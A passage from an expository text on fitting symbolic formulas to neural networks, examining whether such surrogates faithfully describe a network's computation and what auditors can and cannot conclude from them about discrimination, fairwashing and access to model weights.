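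Proving a limit on the error over the whole domain can take a lot of computation. Splitting the range of each of 22 features just once gives 4.2 million boxes. A ReLU network with 200 hidden units can have up to $2^{200}$ combinations of active and inactive units, so a solver has to rule out most of them in large groups. Thrun's proofs, which used ranges in a similar way, covered a network with only five hidden units. Later verification tools can handle far larger networks, but often only for small regions around individual inputs, whereas a global formula needs a limit over the whole domain. The tests of SMPF, symbolic pursuit and SRNet give errors on samples but no proven limits.

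The box may include inputs that could never occur in practice. If the largest gap is at one of them, the proven limit will be higher than necessary. The user can rule out some of these inputs by giving the solver known restrictions, for example that two features never differ by more than 0.1. The proof then covers only inputs that satisfy the restrictions, so a restriction taken from the data may exclude the unusual case that the user most wanted to check.

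## Whether the formula describes the network's computation

A formula can give the same output as a network on every input but compute it in different steps. For example, $x^2-y^2$ and $(x+y)(x-y)$ are always equal. At $x=5$ and $y=3$, both give 16, but the first computes $25-9$ and the second computes $8\times 2$. No test of outputs can show which of the two a network uses.

### Three claims

People who offer a surrogate formula may be claiming that it predicts the network's outputs, follows the network's internal steps, or describes a law of the world the network was trained on. Each claim needs different evidence.

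A researcher can check whether the formula matches the network's outputs by querying the network on new inputs or by proving a limit on the error. To check the internal steps, the researcher has to find the quantity inside the network that corresponds to a step of the formula, and change it. In the example above, if the first intermediate value is raised by 1, a network that squares and subtracts will return $26-9=17$, while one that multiplies will return $9\times 2=18$.

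A formula offered as a law of the world has to match measurements, preferably under conditions that the training data did not cover. Agreement with the network's outputs is poor evidence for such a law, because a faithful formula repeats the network's mistakes. A formula can also predict data better than the model it imitates. SMPF's formulas, for example, predicted the yacht data better than the support vector machine they imitated did.

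### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stayed still.

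The transformer returns positions, so its outputs contain no forces to which one could fit a formula. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further, on about 9,000 systems with one planet each, to return the strength of the force between star and planet. PySR then fitted a formula to 1,000 of its predictions, using the two masses and the distance $r$ as variables. They did this for five random samples. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, but PySR returned the following, leaving out constant factors:

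| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\big)\big/\big(\frac1r+m_2\big)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

All five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the same retrained network made the predictions. Vafa and colleagues call the samples galaxies and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each one. But a fixed function doesn't follow five different laws on five random samples of similar inputs. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions, so PySR returned a different poor approximation each time.

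The formulas support this reading. One of the two masses is the planet's, which in these simulations is never more than a thousandth of the Sun's. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass, the second formula always gives about 0.54, and if $m_2$ is, the fifth always gives about 0.86. Unless the masses were rescaled before the search, at least one of the five "laws" is nearly constant. The retrained network also receives the planet's whole path so far, while PySR's formulas could use only three variables. No formula in those variables can reproduce the network's predictions if they depend on anything else, such as the planet's direction from the star.

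As a control, Vafa and colleagues predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, judging similarity by the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it. In a test that didn't involve formulas, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer on 100 small data sets whose answers depended simply on the masses, positions and velocities, and compared its predictions for new orbits. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the transformer does not readily apply Newton's law to new tasks, but the five formulas give almost no information about what it does instead.

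A network that fails such a test may still contain some trace of the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Formulas fitted to the models' answers did not match Newton's law either, although models of this kind can state the law when asked.

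Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause inside the transformer, which divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represents each bin by its own list of numbers. These numbers are random before training, so they don't initially reflect which bins are close together in space. After training, the best weighted sum of them recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents position this poorly can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. But the transformer predicts positions far more accurately than this, so it presumably recovers finer detail in a later layer or in a form that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

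They then trained their own transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates as plain numbers. When a transformer was given the last 100 positions, weighted sums of its internal numbers gave the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When it was given just two positions, the $R^2$ was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first transformer fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, and the second computes forces, as Newton did. The first also predicted more accurately. If they are right, a network can predict orbits very well without computing forces, and Newton's law would describe the planets' motion without describing how the network predicts it.

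The evidence for the second transformer is weaker than 0.999 suggests. For short time steps, the acceleration is approximately

$$a_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1}-2r_t+r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position at step $t$. This is a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts. A layer that holds all three will therefore score well on a test for the force however the network arrived at its prediction. The approximation is poor where a planet swings close to its star, so it may not account for the whole score. Changing the supposed force inside the network and watching the predicted position would be a better test.

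### The Lorenz experiment

In another experiment, formulas came closer to the real system than the network they were meant to replace. *SymTorch* used the *Lorenz system*, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, in which small differences grow rapidly:

$$\dot z_1 = 10(z_2-z_1), \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1(28-z_3)-z_2, \qquad \dot z_3 = z_1z_2-2.7z_3$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The developers turned the three variables into ten observations using random weighted sums, then trained a model to predict how fast the observations change. In the model, a linear layer compresses the ten observations to three numbers, a small ReLU network predicts the rates of change of these three, and another linear layer converts the result back to ten. PySR fitted one formula to each output of the ReLU network, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The developers then replaced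 the ReLU network with the formulas and, in a second version, also trained the linear layers further.

The training data were the first half of one long trajectory, and the test data were the second half:

| Version | Test error (MSE) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.18 | 0.9991 |
| With formulas | 15.65 | 0.9982 |
| With formulas and further training | 12.66 | 0.9985 |

The network was the most accurate on the single trajectory it was trained on, but both versions with formulas had much lower errors on 200 other trajectories with random starting points. The developers suggest that the network had overfitted to its training trajectory and learned piecemeal rules that failed on others.

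All these errors compare predictions with the true rates of change, so they don't measure fidelity directly, but they do set limits on it. On the test data, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) was 2.86 for the network and 3.96 for the formulas, so the typical gap between their predictions must be at least the difference, 1.10, and at most the sum, 6.82. On the other trajectories, the network had a large error and the formulas a much smaller one, so their predictions must have been far apart. Someone who used the formulas to predict the network's behavior on those trajectories would wrongly expect the network to be accurate.

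The choice of operations probably helped the formulas. PySR can produce only polynomials from addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the Lorenz equations are polynomials. A ReLU network continues in straight lines beyond its training data, while the true rates of change curve.

The formulas approximate the system better than the network did, but they are not the Lorenz equations. *SymTorch* attributes the difference partly to the linear layer, which can use any three weighted sums of the observations as coordinates. But two of the three formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates can't alter that, so these terms must come from the network's errors or from the search.

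### Forces or accelerations

A network can also divide a calculation between its parts in more than one way. In the graph networks trained on particles, the node function turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. By Newton's second law, the acceleration of a particle with mass $m_1$ is

$$a = \frac{1}{m_1}\sum_k F_k = \sum_k \frac{F_k}{m_1}$$

In the left-hand version, each message is a force, and the node function divides the sum of the messages by the mass. In the right-hand version, each message is already an acceleration, and the node function just returns the sum. If forces of 6 and 4 act on a particle of mass 2, the first network computes $(6+4)/2$ and the second computes $6/2+4/2$, which both equal 5. The networks would agree for any other particles too, so a formula for the whole network fits both equally well.

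Recording the messages shows whether they are forces or accelerations. In the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ simulations, the force is proportional to both masses, but *SymTorch* reports that the fitted formulas omit the receiving particle's mass, $m_1$. Those messages are therefore accelerations, although the experiment is usually described as recovering forces. The examples for charges and springs also omit $m_1$, but there the force doesn't depend on it and an acceleration would have it in the denominator, so those messages are forces. The same type of network thus seems to have divided the calculation differently in different simulations, each time leaving $m_1$ out of the message.

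If a network doesn't mix or rescale its messages, a researcher could test whether a message is a force or an acceleration by adding 1 to it and measuring the change in the particle's predicted acceleration. If the message is a force, the acceleration rises by one half for a particle of mass 2 and by one quarter for a particle of mass 4. If the message is an acceleration, it rises by 1 for both.

### Matching the direction of change

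Messages that add up leave a network little room to disguise what it has learned. An ordinary hidden unit has more, because it may hold $y+\sin y$ or $y^3$ where a person would write $y$. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, proposes a search that ignores such disguises. Suppose that a classifier computes $\sigma(f(x))$, where $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability, and that

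$$f(x) = \phi(g(x))$$

Here $g$ is a quantity with a short formula and $\phi$ is a reversible function that may have no short formula. Wetzel puts every $f$ of this form for a given $g$ into one class, because each can be computed from any other and so all contain the same information. The aim is to find a readable member of the class without identifying $\phi$.

The chain rule makes this possible:

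$$\nabla f(x) = \phi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes in each input direction. Since $\phi'$ is a single number at each input, it changes the gradient's length but not the line it points along. For example, let $g=x_1^2+2x_2^2$ and $f=g^3$. At the point $(1,1)$, the gradient of $g$ is $(2,4)$ and that of $f$ is $(54,108)$. Dividing each by its length gives $(0.447,\,0.894)$. Wetzel's program removes the final $\sigma$, computes these scaled gradients at the data points, and uses PySR's search engine to search for a formula with the same scaled gradients. If $\phi$ is decreasing, the gradients of $f$ and $g$ point in opposite directions and the search finds the negative of $g$.

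Two classifiers can share a decision boundary and still belong to different classes in this sense. One of Wetzel's experiments shows the difference. He trained a network on points labelled by the rule

$$\frac{x_1x_2}{D} > 1, \qquad D=(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2$$

and the search returned $x_1x_2-D$. Wetzel says that the method failed to learn the division and probably found an approximation to it. But $D$ is positive, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0, and the two formulas have the same boundary. Away from the boundary they are different quantities. With $x_1x_2=2$ and $D=1$, or $x_1x_2=4$ and $D=3$, the difference is 1 both times, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. The network saw only the labels, so nothing required it to learn the ratio. It may have learned something closer to the difference, and the formula would then be right about the network.

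Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two good approximations in six experiments of this kind. A seventh tests whether the method finds the solution the network uses when the task has several. Both $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ are above 1 in one class and below 1 in the other, so either product alone is enough to classify the data. Symbolic regression on the labels used only $x_1x_2$. The gradient method returned $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. This sum correlated very strongly with the network's output, but neither product did so alone.

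Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the rival formula was fitted to the labels, not to the network's outputs. A search that queried the network at $x_1x_2=1.5$ and $x_3x_4=0.1$, a combination missing from the data, could have revealed that $x_1x_2$ alone doesn't decide the class.

The method needs the network's gradients and works best on networks without the sharp corners of ReLU units. It also discards $\phi$ and the threshold between the classes, so the user has to fit these afterwards to get a prediction. It gives no information about a network with a single input, because every increasing function of one variable has the same scaled gradient. Wetzel calls the result a functional interpretation, meaning that it identifies the quantity the output depends on but not how the network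 computes that quantity.

Applying the method to hidden units gives some information about the steps in between. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, used *Siamese networks*, which learn to judge whether two inputs belong together. One such network received pairs of measurements of a moving particle and had to decide whether they came from the same trajectory. A particle's energy stays constant along its path, so it is a useful thing to compute, but the training data never mentioned it. For a particle with energy $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2+e^{x+1}$, the search on a hidden unit returned

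$$v^2+x^2+e^{x+1.684}$$

The formula looks wrong but is almost exactly twice the energy, since $2e^{x+1}\approx e^{x+1.693}$. In 12 experiments, Patel and Wetzel recovered known quantities such as energy, angular momentum and the determinant of a matrix. In a Siamese network, the step after the hidden units is also known, because the network measures how far apart their values are for the two inputs. In most networks the later steps are unknown. The method also fails when a quantity is spread over several units, as in the standard graph networks with 100 message components.

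### Putting the formula into the network

The substitution test removes a component, puts the formula in its place and measures how the whole network's output changes. It can detect errors that a measure of average fit would miss. Suppose a component returns two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A formula that reproduces the first perfectly and replaces the second with its mean has a combined $R^2$ of 0.9999. The substitution test would still reveal the error, because the formula would ruin the network's output.

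If replacing a component with a formula hardly changes the network's output, the formula is an adequate replacement on the inputs tested. That may be because the formula is accurate or because the component matters little. For example, when *SymTorch* replaced a single block of a language model with formulas, the replacement did almost as much damage as removing the block. A small change is good evidence that the formula is accurate only if removing the component does much more damage.

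The comparison should also be with the original network's outputs, not the true values. In the Lorenz experiment, replacing a component of the network with formulas lowered the error on new trajectories. A perfect copy of the component would have left the error unchanged, so the formulas did not reproduce it exactly.

Training the network further after swapping in the formula makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a component doubles its input and the next layer multiplies by 3. If the formula omits the doubling, the final output is half as large as it should be. Further training can correct the output by changing the 3 to a 6, but the formula still describes the original component incorrectly. Success after further training therefore shows only that some network containing the formula can do the task.

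How much of a formula's error further training can hide depends on what the rest of the network can learn. In the Lorenz model, training lowered the error from 15.65 to 12.66, compared with 8.18 for the original network, so it removed about 40% of the extra error. The layers around the formulas are linear, so they could correct only errors that a linear change of coordinates can fix. But after those layers changed, the variables in the formulas no longer stood for quite the same weighted sums of the observations. A deep network with many other non-linear layers could compensate for much more, perhaps even for a useless formula. Researchers can check this by replacing the formula with a constant and training for equally long. They should also report the result before any further training, as *SymTorch* does for the Lorenz model.

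Replacing part of a network with a formula, without further training, can give some evidence about the network's internal steps. If someone puts a formula for forces into a graph network whose messages are accelerations, every predicted acceleration will be too large by a factor of $m_1$. The test can therefore distinguish a network whose messages are forces from one whose messages are accelerations, even if their original outputs are the same. But it only tests what the edge function passes to the rest of the network. The edge function's three hidden layers of 300 units may compute $m_2\Delta x/r^3$ by steps that look nothing like the formula, and the test can't detect this because it replaces all three layers at once.

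## What an auditor can conclude

An auditor examines a network on behalf of other people, such as a regulator, a court or a lender's customers. The auditor usually wants to answer a specific question, like whether the network uses race or treats older applicants worse. A surrogate formula is *complete* for such a question if it omits nothing about the network that could change the answer.

A complete formula holds for all inputs relevant to the question, including rare ones. It contains every variable that affects the network's output and any internal steps that matter to the question. Suppose a lender's network doesn't receive race as an input, but one of its hidden units estimates race from postcode and surname. A formula in postcode and surname could match every output of the network and still not show the auditor that this estimate exists.

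The internal steps can also matter legally. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation in some places, including the European Union. It also cites a US government report that says an accurate explanation must reflect the real reason for the output or the system's real process. A close match between a formula's outputs and the network's doesn't show that the formula does either.

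Each kind of formula covers the three parts to a different extent:

| Explanation | Inputs covered | Variables covered | Internal steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for the network (SMPF) | Those sampled | Those that survive the search | None |
| One formula per part (SymTorch) | Those recorded | Those each formula keeps | Values passed between the parts |
| Local formula (GPX, SLIME) | Those near one case | Those that matter near that case | None |
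| Formula matched to gradients (Wetzel) | The data points | Those that survive the search | A quantity the output depends on |
| Model built as a formula | All | All | All |

The last row is complete because the formula is the model. Even then, a model that uses postcode may in effect sort people by race, and the auditor needs data about people to detect this.

### Presence and absence

It is much easier to show that a network uses a variable than to show that it doesn't. If a formula contains age, the auditor can test whether the network uses it by changing only the age in a real application and running the network again. A different score proves that it does. For example, SRNet's income formula contained a code for race, and anyone with access to the network could have changed that code for each person and checked whether the output changed.

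To show that the network ignores age, the auditor would have to know that changing only an applicant's age never affects the output, for any applicant. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. A formula that leaves out age doesn't provide that guarantee, because the search may have dropped age for reasons unrelated to the network, such as another variable standing in for it or a sample with too few older people.

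The search can also lose a feature by accident. In the method of Abroshan and colleagues, no step after generating the first random trees creates a new connection to a feature. If none of the surviving trees is connected to a feature such as age, that feature can't return in that run, however much the network depends on it.

### A rule that affects one applicant in 200

The most systematic reason for losing a variable is the penalty on complexity. Suppose a lender's network gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves scores above 0.5. It subtracts 0.3 from the score of anybody over 70, and 0.5% of applicants are over 70. A formula matches the network perfectly except that it lacks this rule. Its mean squared error is

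$$0.005 \times 0.3^2 = 0.00045$$

If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, this corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.993, which SMPF's formulas also achieved on the yacht network.

Among 100,000 applicants, 500 are over 70. If 300 of them would otherwise have scored between 0.5 and 0.8, the network rejects them because of its age rule, while the formula approves them. The formula and the network then agree on 99.7% of all applicants, but on only 40% of those over 70.

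SMPF adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each edge. A separate term for age needs two edges, so the formula without the rule scores better whenever $2\lambda$ is above 0.00045, the loss that the rule removes. The rule also gets a low selection score in PySR. If unrelated error in the formula contributes 0.002 to the loss, adding $-0.3\cdot(\text{age}>70)$ takes six nodes and reduces the loss from 0.00245 to 0.002, which gives a score of 0.034. A change that halves the loss with two nodes scores ten times as much.

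In general, leaving out an effect of size $d$ on a share $p$ of applicants adds about $pd^2$ to the error, if the rest of the formula stays the same:

| Effect left out | Share affected | Change in score | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate effect on a sizeable group | 10% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The age rule | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.00045 |
| Slight effect, up or down, on everybody | 100% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
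| Severe effect on very few | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.000125 |

If each effect takes the same number of nodes, raising the penalty on formula size first removes the effect that reduces the average error least, even when that effect does the most harm to each person it affects. A drop of 0.3 in the model's output for one applicant in 200 counts about as much in the search as a variation of 0.02 for everybody.

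The auditor can make the missing rule easier to detect by using a sample with ages spread evenly from 18 to 90. Then 28% of the cases are over 70, and leaving out the rule adds 0.025 to the error, 56 times as much as before. The auditor can also measure agreement separately for each age group, which would expose the 40%. Both remedies require someone to suspect that age matters. If the rule applied only to self-employed people over 70 in one district, changing the age on ordinary applications would rarely trigger it, and few auditors would think to check such a small group.

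### When the auditor can't query the network

The example assumes that the auditor can run the network on chosen inputs. But often an auditor has only a table of people, their scores, and what happened to them later. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. They train one readable model to predict the scores and a second, of the same type, to predict the true outcomes. Where the two models differ, the scoring program may be treating people differently from what their outcomes would justify.

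Both models add up one curve per feature, with extra terms for some pairs of features. This lets the auditor subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and see at which ages the scores are too high or too low. Tan and colleagues build the curves from many small decision trees and read them as graphs, so their method is not symbolic regression. Formulas that add up separate terms would allow the same comparison.

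The method was first tried on programs whose workings were partly known. One of these, a simple score for deciding whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other signs. The readable model recovered these weights and gave zero to all other features. For a Chicago police score, it gave importance to the eight features the police say they use and none to eight others, including race and sex.

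In the COMPAS audit, the two models closely matched on the number of earlier offences but differed on race and sex. COMPAS rated African Americans and women as higher risks, and white people as lower risks, than the recorded outcomes supported. The models also differed for people over 70, but fewer than 35 people, or 0.5% of the data, were that old. The recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination, so a match between the two models would not have shown that COMPAS is fair.

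These findings depend on how well the readable model imitates COMPAS, and the imitation wasn't very good. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked some of the variables COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. If a missing variable affects both the score and the outcome, the two readable models should make errors on the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three programs they audited.

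A correlation of this size is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with every model type's failure to imitate COMPAS. Adding 3,000 people to the training data also hardly helped, which makes a shortage of data a less likely cause. However, the test can detect only missing variables that also help to predict the outcome. If a program penalised people for something irrelevant to their behaviour, leaving out that variable would make the imitation of the score less accurate but not the prediction of the outcome, so the errors would not be correlated. An auditor looking for discrimination may care most about this kind of variable.

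Tan and colleagues deliberately include race as an input to the readable model, even if the program under audit may not use it. An effect of race in the readable model means that people who are alike on the other recorded features get different scores depending on race. The program could produce that difference without using race, through a variable missing from the table. Rudin's objection to inferring from a surrogate that COMPAS uses race therefore applies here too. Without querying the program, the auditor can't tell whether it uses race.

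### Accurate explanations that mislead

A formula can leave out a variable that the network uses, even if it matches the network's output on every real case. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data, and the network approves a case if $x_2$ is at least 0. A formula that approves a case if $x_1$ is at least 0 matches the network on all the data. If the law forbids using $x_2$ but allows $x_1$, the formula hides the network's use of the forbidden feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use this example to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Querying the network with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ would expose the difference, but no such case occurs in the data.

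They also tested how people react to such explanations. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender and ignored two things that law students consider relevant, earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. They then showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three sets of rules that imitated it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

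| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared. They drew these conclusions even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed only correlations. Of six other students who could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, only one trusted the model.

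Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that selecting one explanation from many can also mislead. They trained a random forest to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The forest put men and women in the higher class at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. Among the many short lists of rules they generated to imitate the forest, they found one that agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Being male ranked second among the features by influence in the forest and last in the rules.

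The result was more extreme for explanations of single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the forest had placed in the lower class, Aïvodji and colleagues found rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues at first found that favourable explanations agreed with the model slightly less for people outside the group being explained, which might have helped auditors notice that the explanations had been selected. But their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that such explanations can also hold for new people, and even for other models. It proposes reporting the whole range of unfairness among explanations that imitate the model about equally well. If equally faithful formulas put the gap anywhere between 5 and 14 points, an auditor can't determine its size from any one of them.

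*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes comparing fidelity between groups as one way to detect a favourable selection, but notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference and that detection can't rule out the practice in general. The lending formula would show a large difference, with 40% agreement for people over 70 and 100% for everyone else, even though nobody had tried to hide anything. A large difference shows that the formula is missing something, but not whether anyone intended it.

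An auditor who can query the network doesn't need the formula to answer a question about group averages. Anyone who runs the forest on the same people can calculate the 13-point gap from its outputs. The false rules can mislead only someone who sees the explanation instead of the model.

### Who makes the choices

Whoever runs a symbolic regression can influence the result in many ways, deliberately or not. They decide which variables and operations the search can use, and the formula can't contain any others. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field choose the function families, which is sensible for a scientist but awkward if the expert works for the company under audit. Their own five families include no sudden step, so a formula built from them could show a cut-off at age 70 only as a slope or a bend.

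The user also picks one formula from several. Vent and colleagues' five formulas for particle jets had the same AUC but different structures, so choosing between them was a matter of taste. Suppose a lender's staff run the search with ten random seeds, and seven of the resulting formulas contain age. If the staff keep the formula that looks most sensible, they may discard those seven without meaning to deceive anyone. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the sample, running the search independently, and fixing the rule for selecting a formula before seeing the results.

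### What access to the weights adds

How much an auditor can do independently depends on their access to the system. Casper and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access, which lets the auditor run the system on chosen inputs, from *white-box* access to its weights, internal values and gradients, with *grey-box* access in between. *Outside-the-box* access, which they also describe, covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

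White-box access makes it easier to find where a formula fails. The gradient of the gap between the formula's output and the network's shows how to change an input to widen that gap, so the auditor can search for failures instead of waiting for a random sample to include one. The auditor can also put the formula into the network and measure the effect, or check whether a hidden unit estimates race.

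The weights can sometimes even prove absence. If all the weights leading from an input are zero, the network ignores that input for every applicant. More often they are small, but the chain-rule limit on a network's slope still shows how much the input can matter. With one hidden layer of $\sigma$ units and a plain weighted sum at the end, raising the input by 1 can change the output by at most

$$\frac14\sum_i |v_iw_i|$$

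where $w_i$ is the weight from that input to hidden unit $i$ and $v_i$ is the weight from the unit to the output. If the sum is 0.04, the input can't move any score by more than 0.01. No number of queries could establish this, though the limit is much looser for deep networks.

With outside-the-box access, an auditor can also use the training data to find which groups are rare and sample them separately, and may learn from the documentation that a program computes one of the inputs from something sensitive. Developers worry that audits will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through a controlled interface, or on site under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

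*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. But black-box answers are reliable only if the company runs the same network for the auditor as for its customers. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the system's behaviour on them. A formula fitted to the adjusted answers would accurately describe behaviour that customers don't see. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), nobody yet knows how to design audits that withstand advanced manipulation.

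White-box access also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will understand every internal step. Hindustan Times reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had been able to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. If the sample is representative, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons have no single main meaning. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture even of the neurons that do have one, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something different in combination with another.

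### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

An auditor who has a network's weights could judge an explanation by the accuracy it helps guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for explanations of a network's internal steps. A program takes the weights and the explanation, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst possible value. A good explanation leaves little open, so the program can guarantee a high accuracy after a short calculation.

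The test networks were 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. People can understand how they do this. A mechanism called attention sets how much weight each number gets, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculation steps |
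|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside; it tries all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| The full account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof is shorter because if such a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The last proof simplifies the network further, and the guarantee drops because the explanation is only approximately true. With proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the explanation fitted better. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness, though the relationship was loose.

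The main obstacle to a proof is that small unexplained errors add up. Ten errors of 0.01 in random directions usually combine to about 0.03, but a proof has to allow for 0.1. When a network multiplies its parts together, the gap between the typical case and the worst case grows much faster. In one attempt, the proven limit on an error was orders of magnitude above the true error, so the guarantee was worthless.

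A surrogate formula fitted only to outputs would probably score badly on this test. It doesn't describe any part of the network's calculation, so the program can't use it to shorten the proof. Formulas for separate parts of the network should do better, at least if each part is small enough to check. There seem to be no published scores of this kind for SMPF, SRNet or SymTorch.

The guarantee also has to concern the right quantity. Even if a proof showed that the lending formula agrees with the network for at least 99.5% of applicants, the age rule would still fit within the remaining 0.5%. Gross and colleagues' method works for other measures and other groups of inputs, so the auditor could ask for a guarantee that covers only applicants over 70, but somebody would again have to think of that group first.

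*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Researchers have extended these proofs to networks that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic like that on a clock face, and related algebraic tasks, but their reach is still limited. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main difficulty with larger models is that each proof must be written by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings only near a single input, and demonstrates its method across at most four layers in an artificial transformer. An auditor could not use these methods today to certify an explanation of a large commercial model.

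### What a report should disclose

Without a proof, readers have to judge a surrogate formula by how its makers produced and tested it. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. For a surrogate formula, the report should also name whoever chose the variables and operations, and give the details below. The right-hand column imagines what an auditor might write about the lender:

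| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Personal loans, applicants aged 18 to 90; not tested on business loans |
| Sampling | 20,000 past applications, plus 5,000 with ages spread evenly |
| Worst error found | 0.31, for an applicant aged 74, after a search guided by gradients; not a proven limit |
| Seeds | 20 runs, of which 13 produced a formula containing age |
| Rejected formulas | All 20 Pareto fronts and the selection rule, fixed in advance; among formulas of similar accuracy, the effect of being over 70 ranges from 0 to −0.3 |
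| Checks on the network | Changing the age from 65 to 75 on 500 real applications lowered the score every time |

Reporting the rejected formulas takes little extra work because the search has already produced them. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that future research do something similar by looking through the last population of trees to see which features keep many connections. If a variable appears in most of the rejected formulas but not in the chosen one, the auditor should test that variable on the network.

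From the last row of the table, an auditor can conclude that the network lowers scores for older applicants, at least on applications like those tested. A finding of no effect needs more careful wording. If changing the recorded gender on 3,000 randomly chosen applications never altered a decision, the auditor can write with 95% confidence that it would alter at most about 0.1% of decisions on similar applications, but not that the network ignores gender, even if gender appears in none of the 20 formulas.
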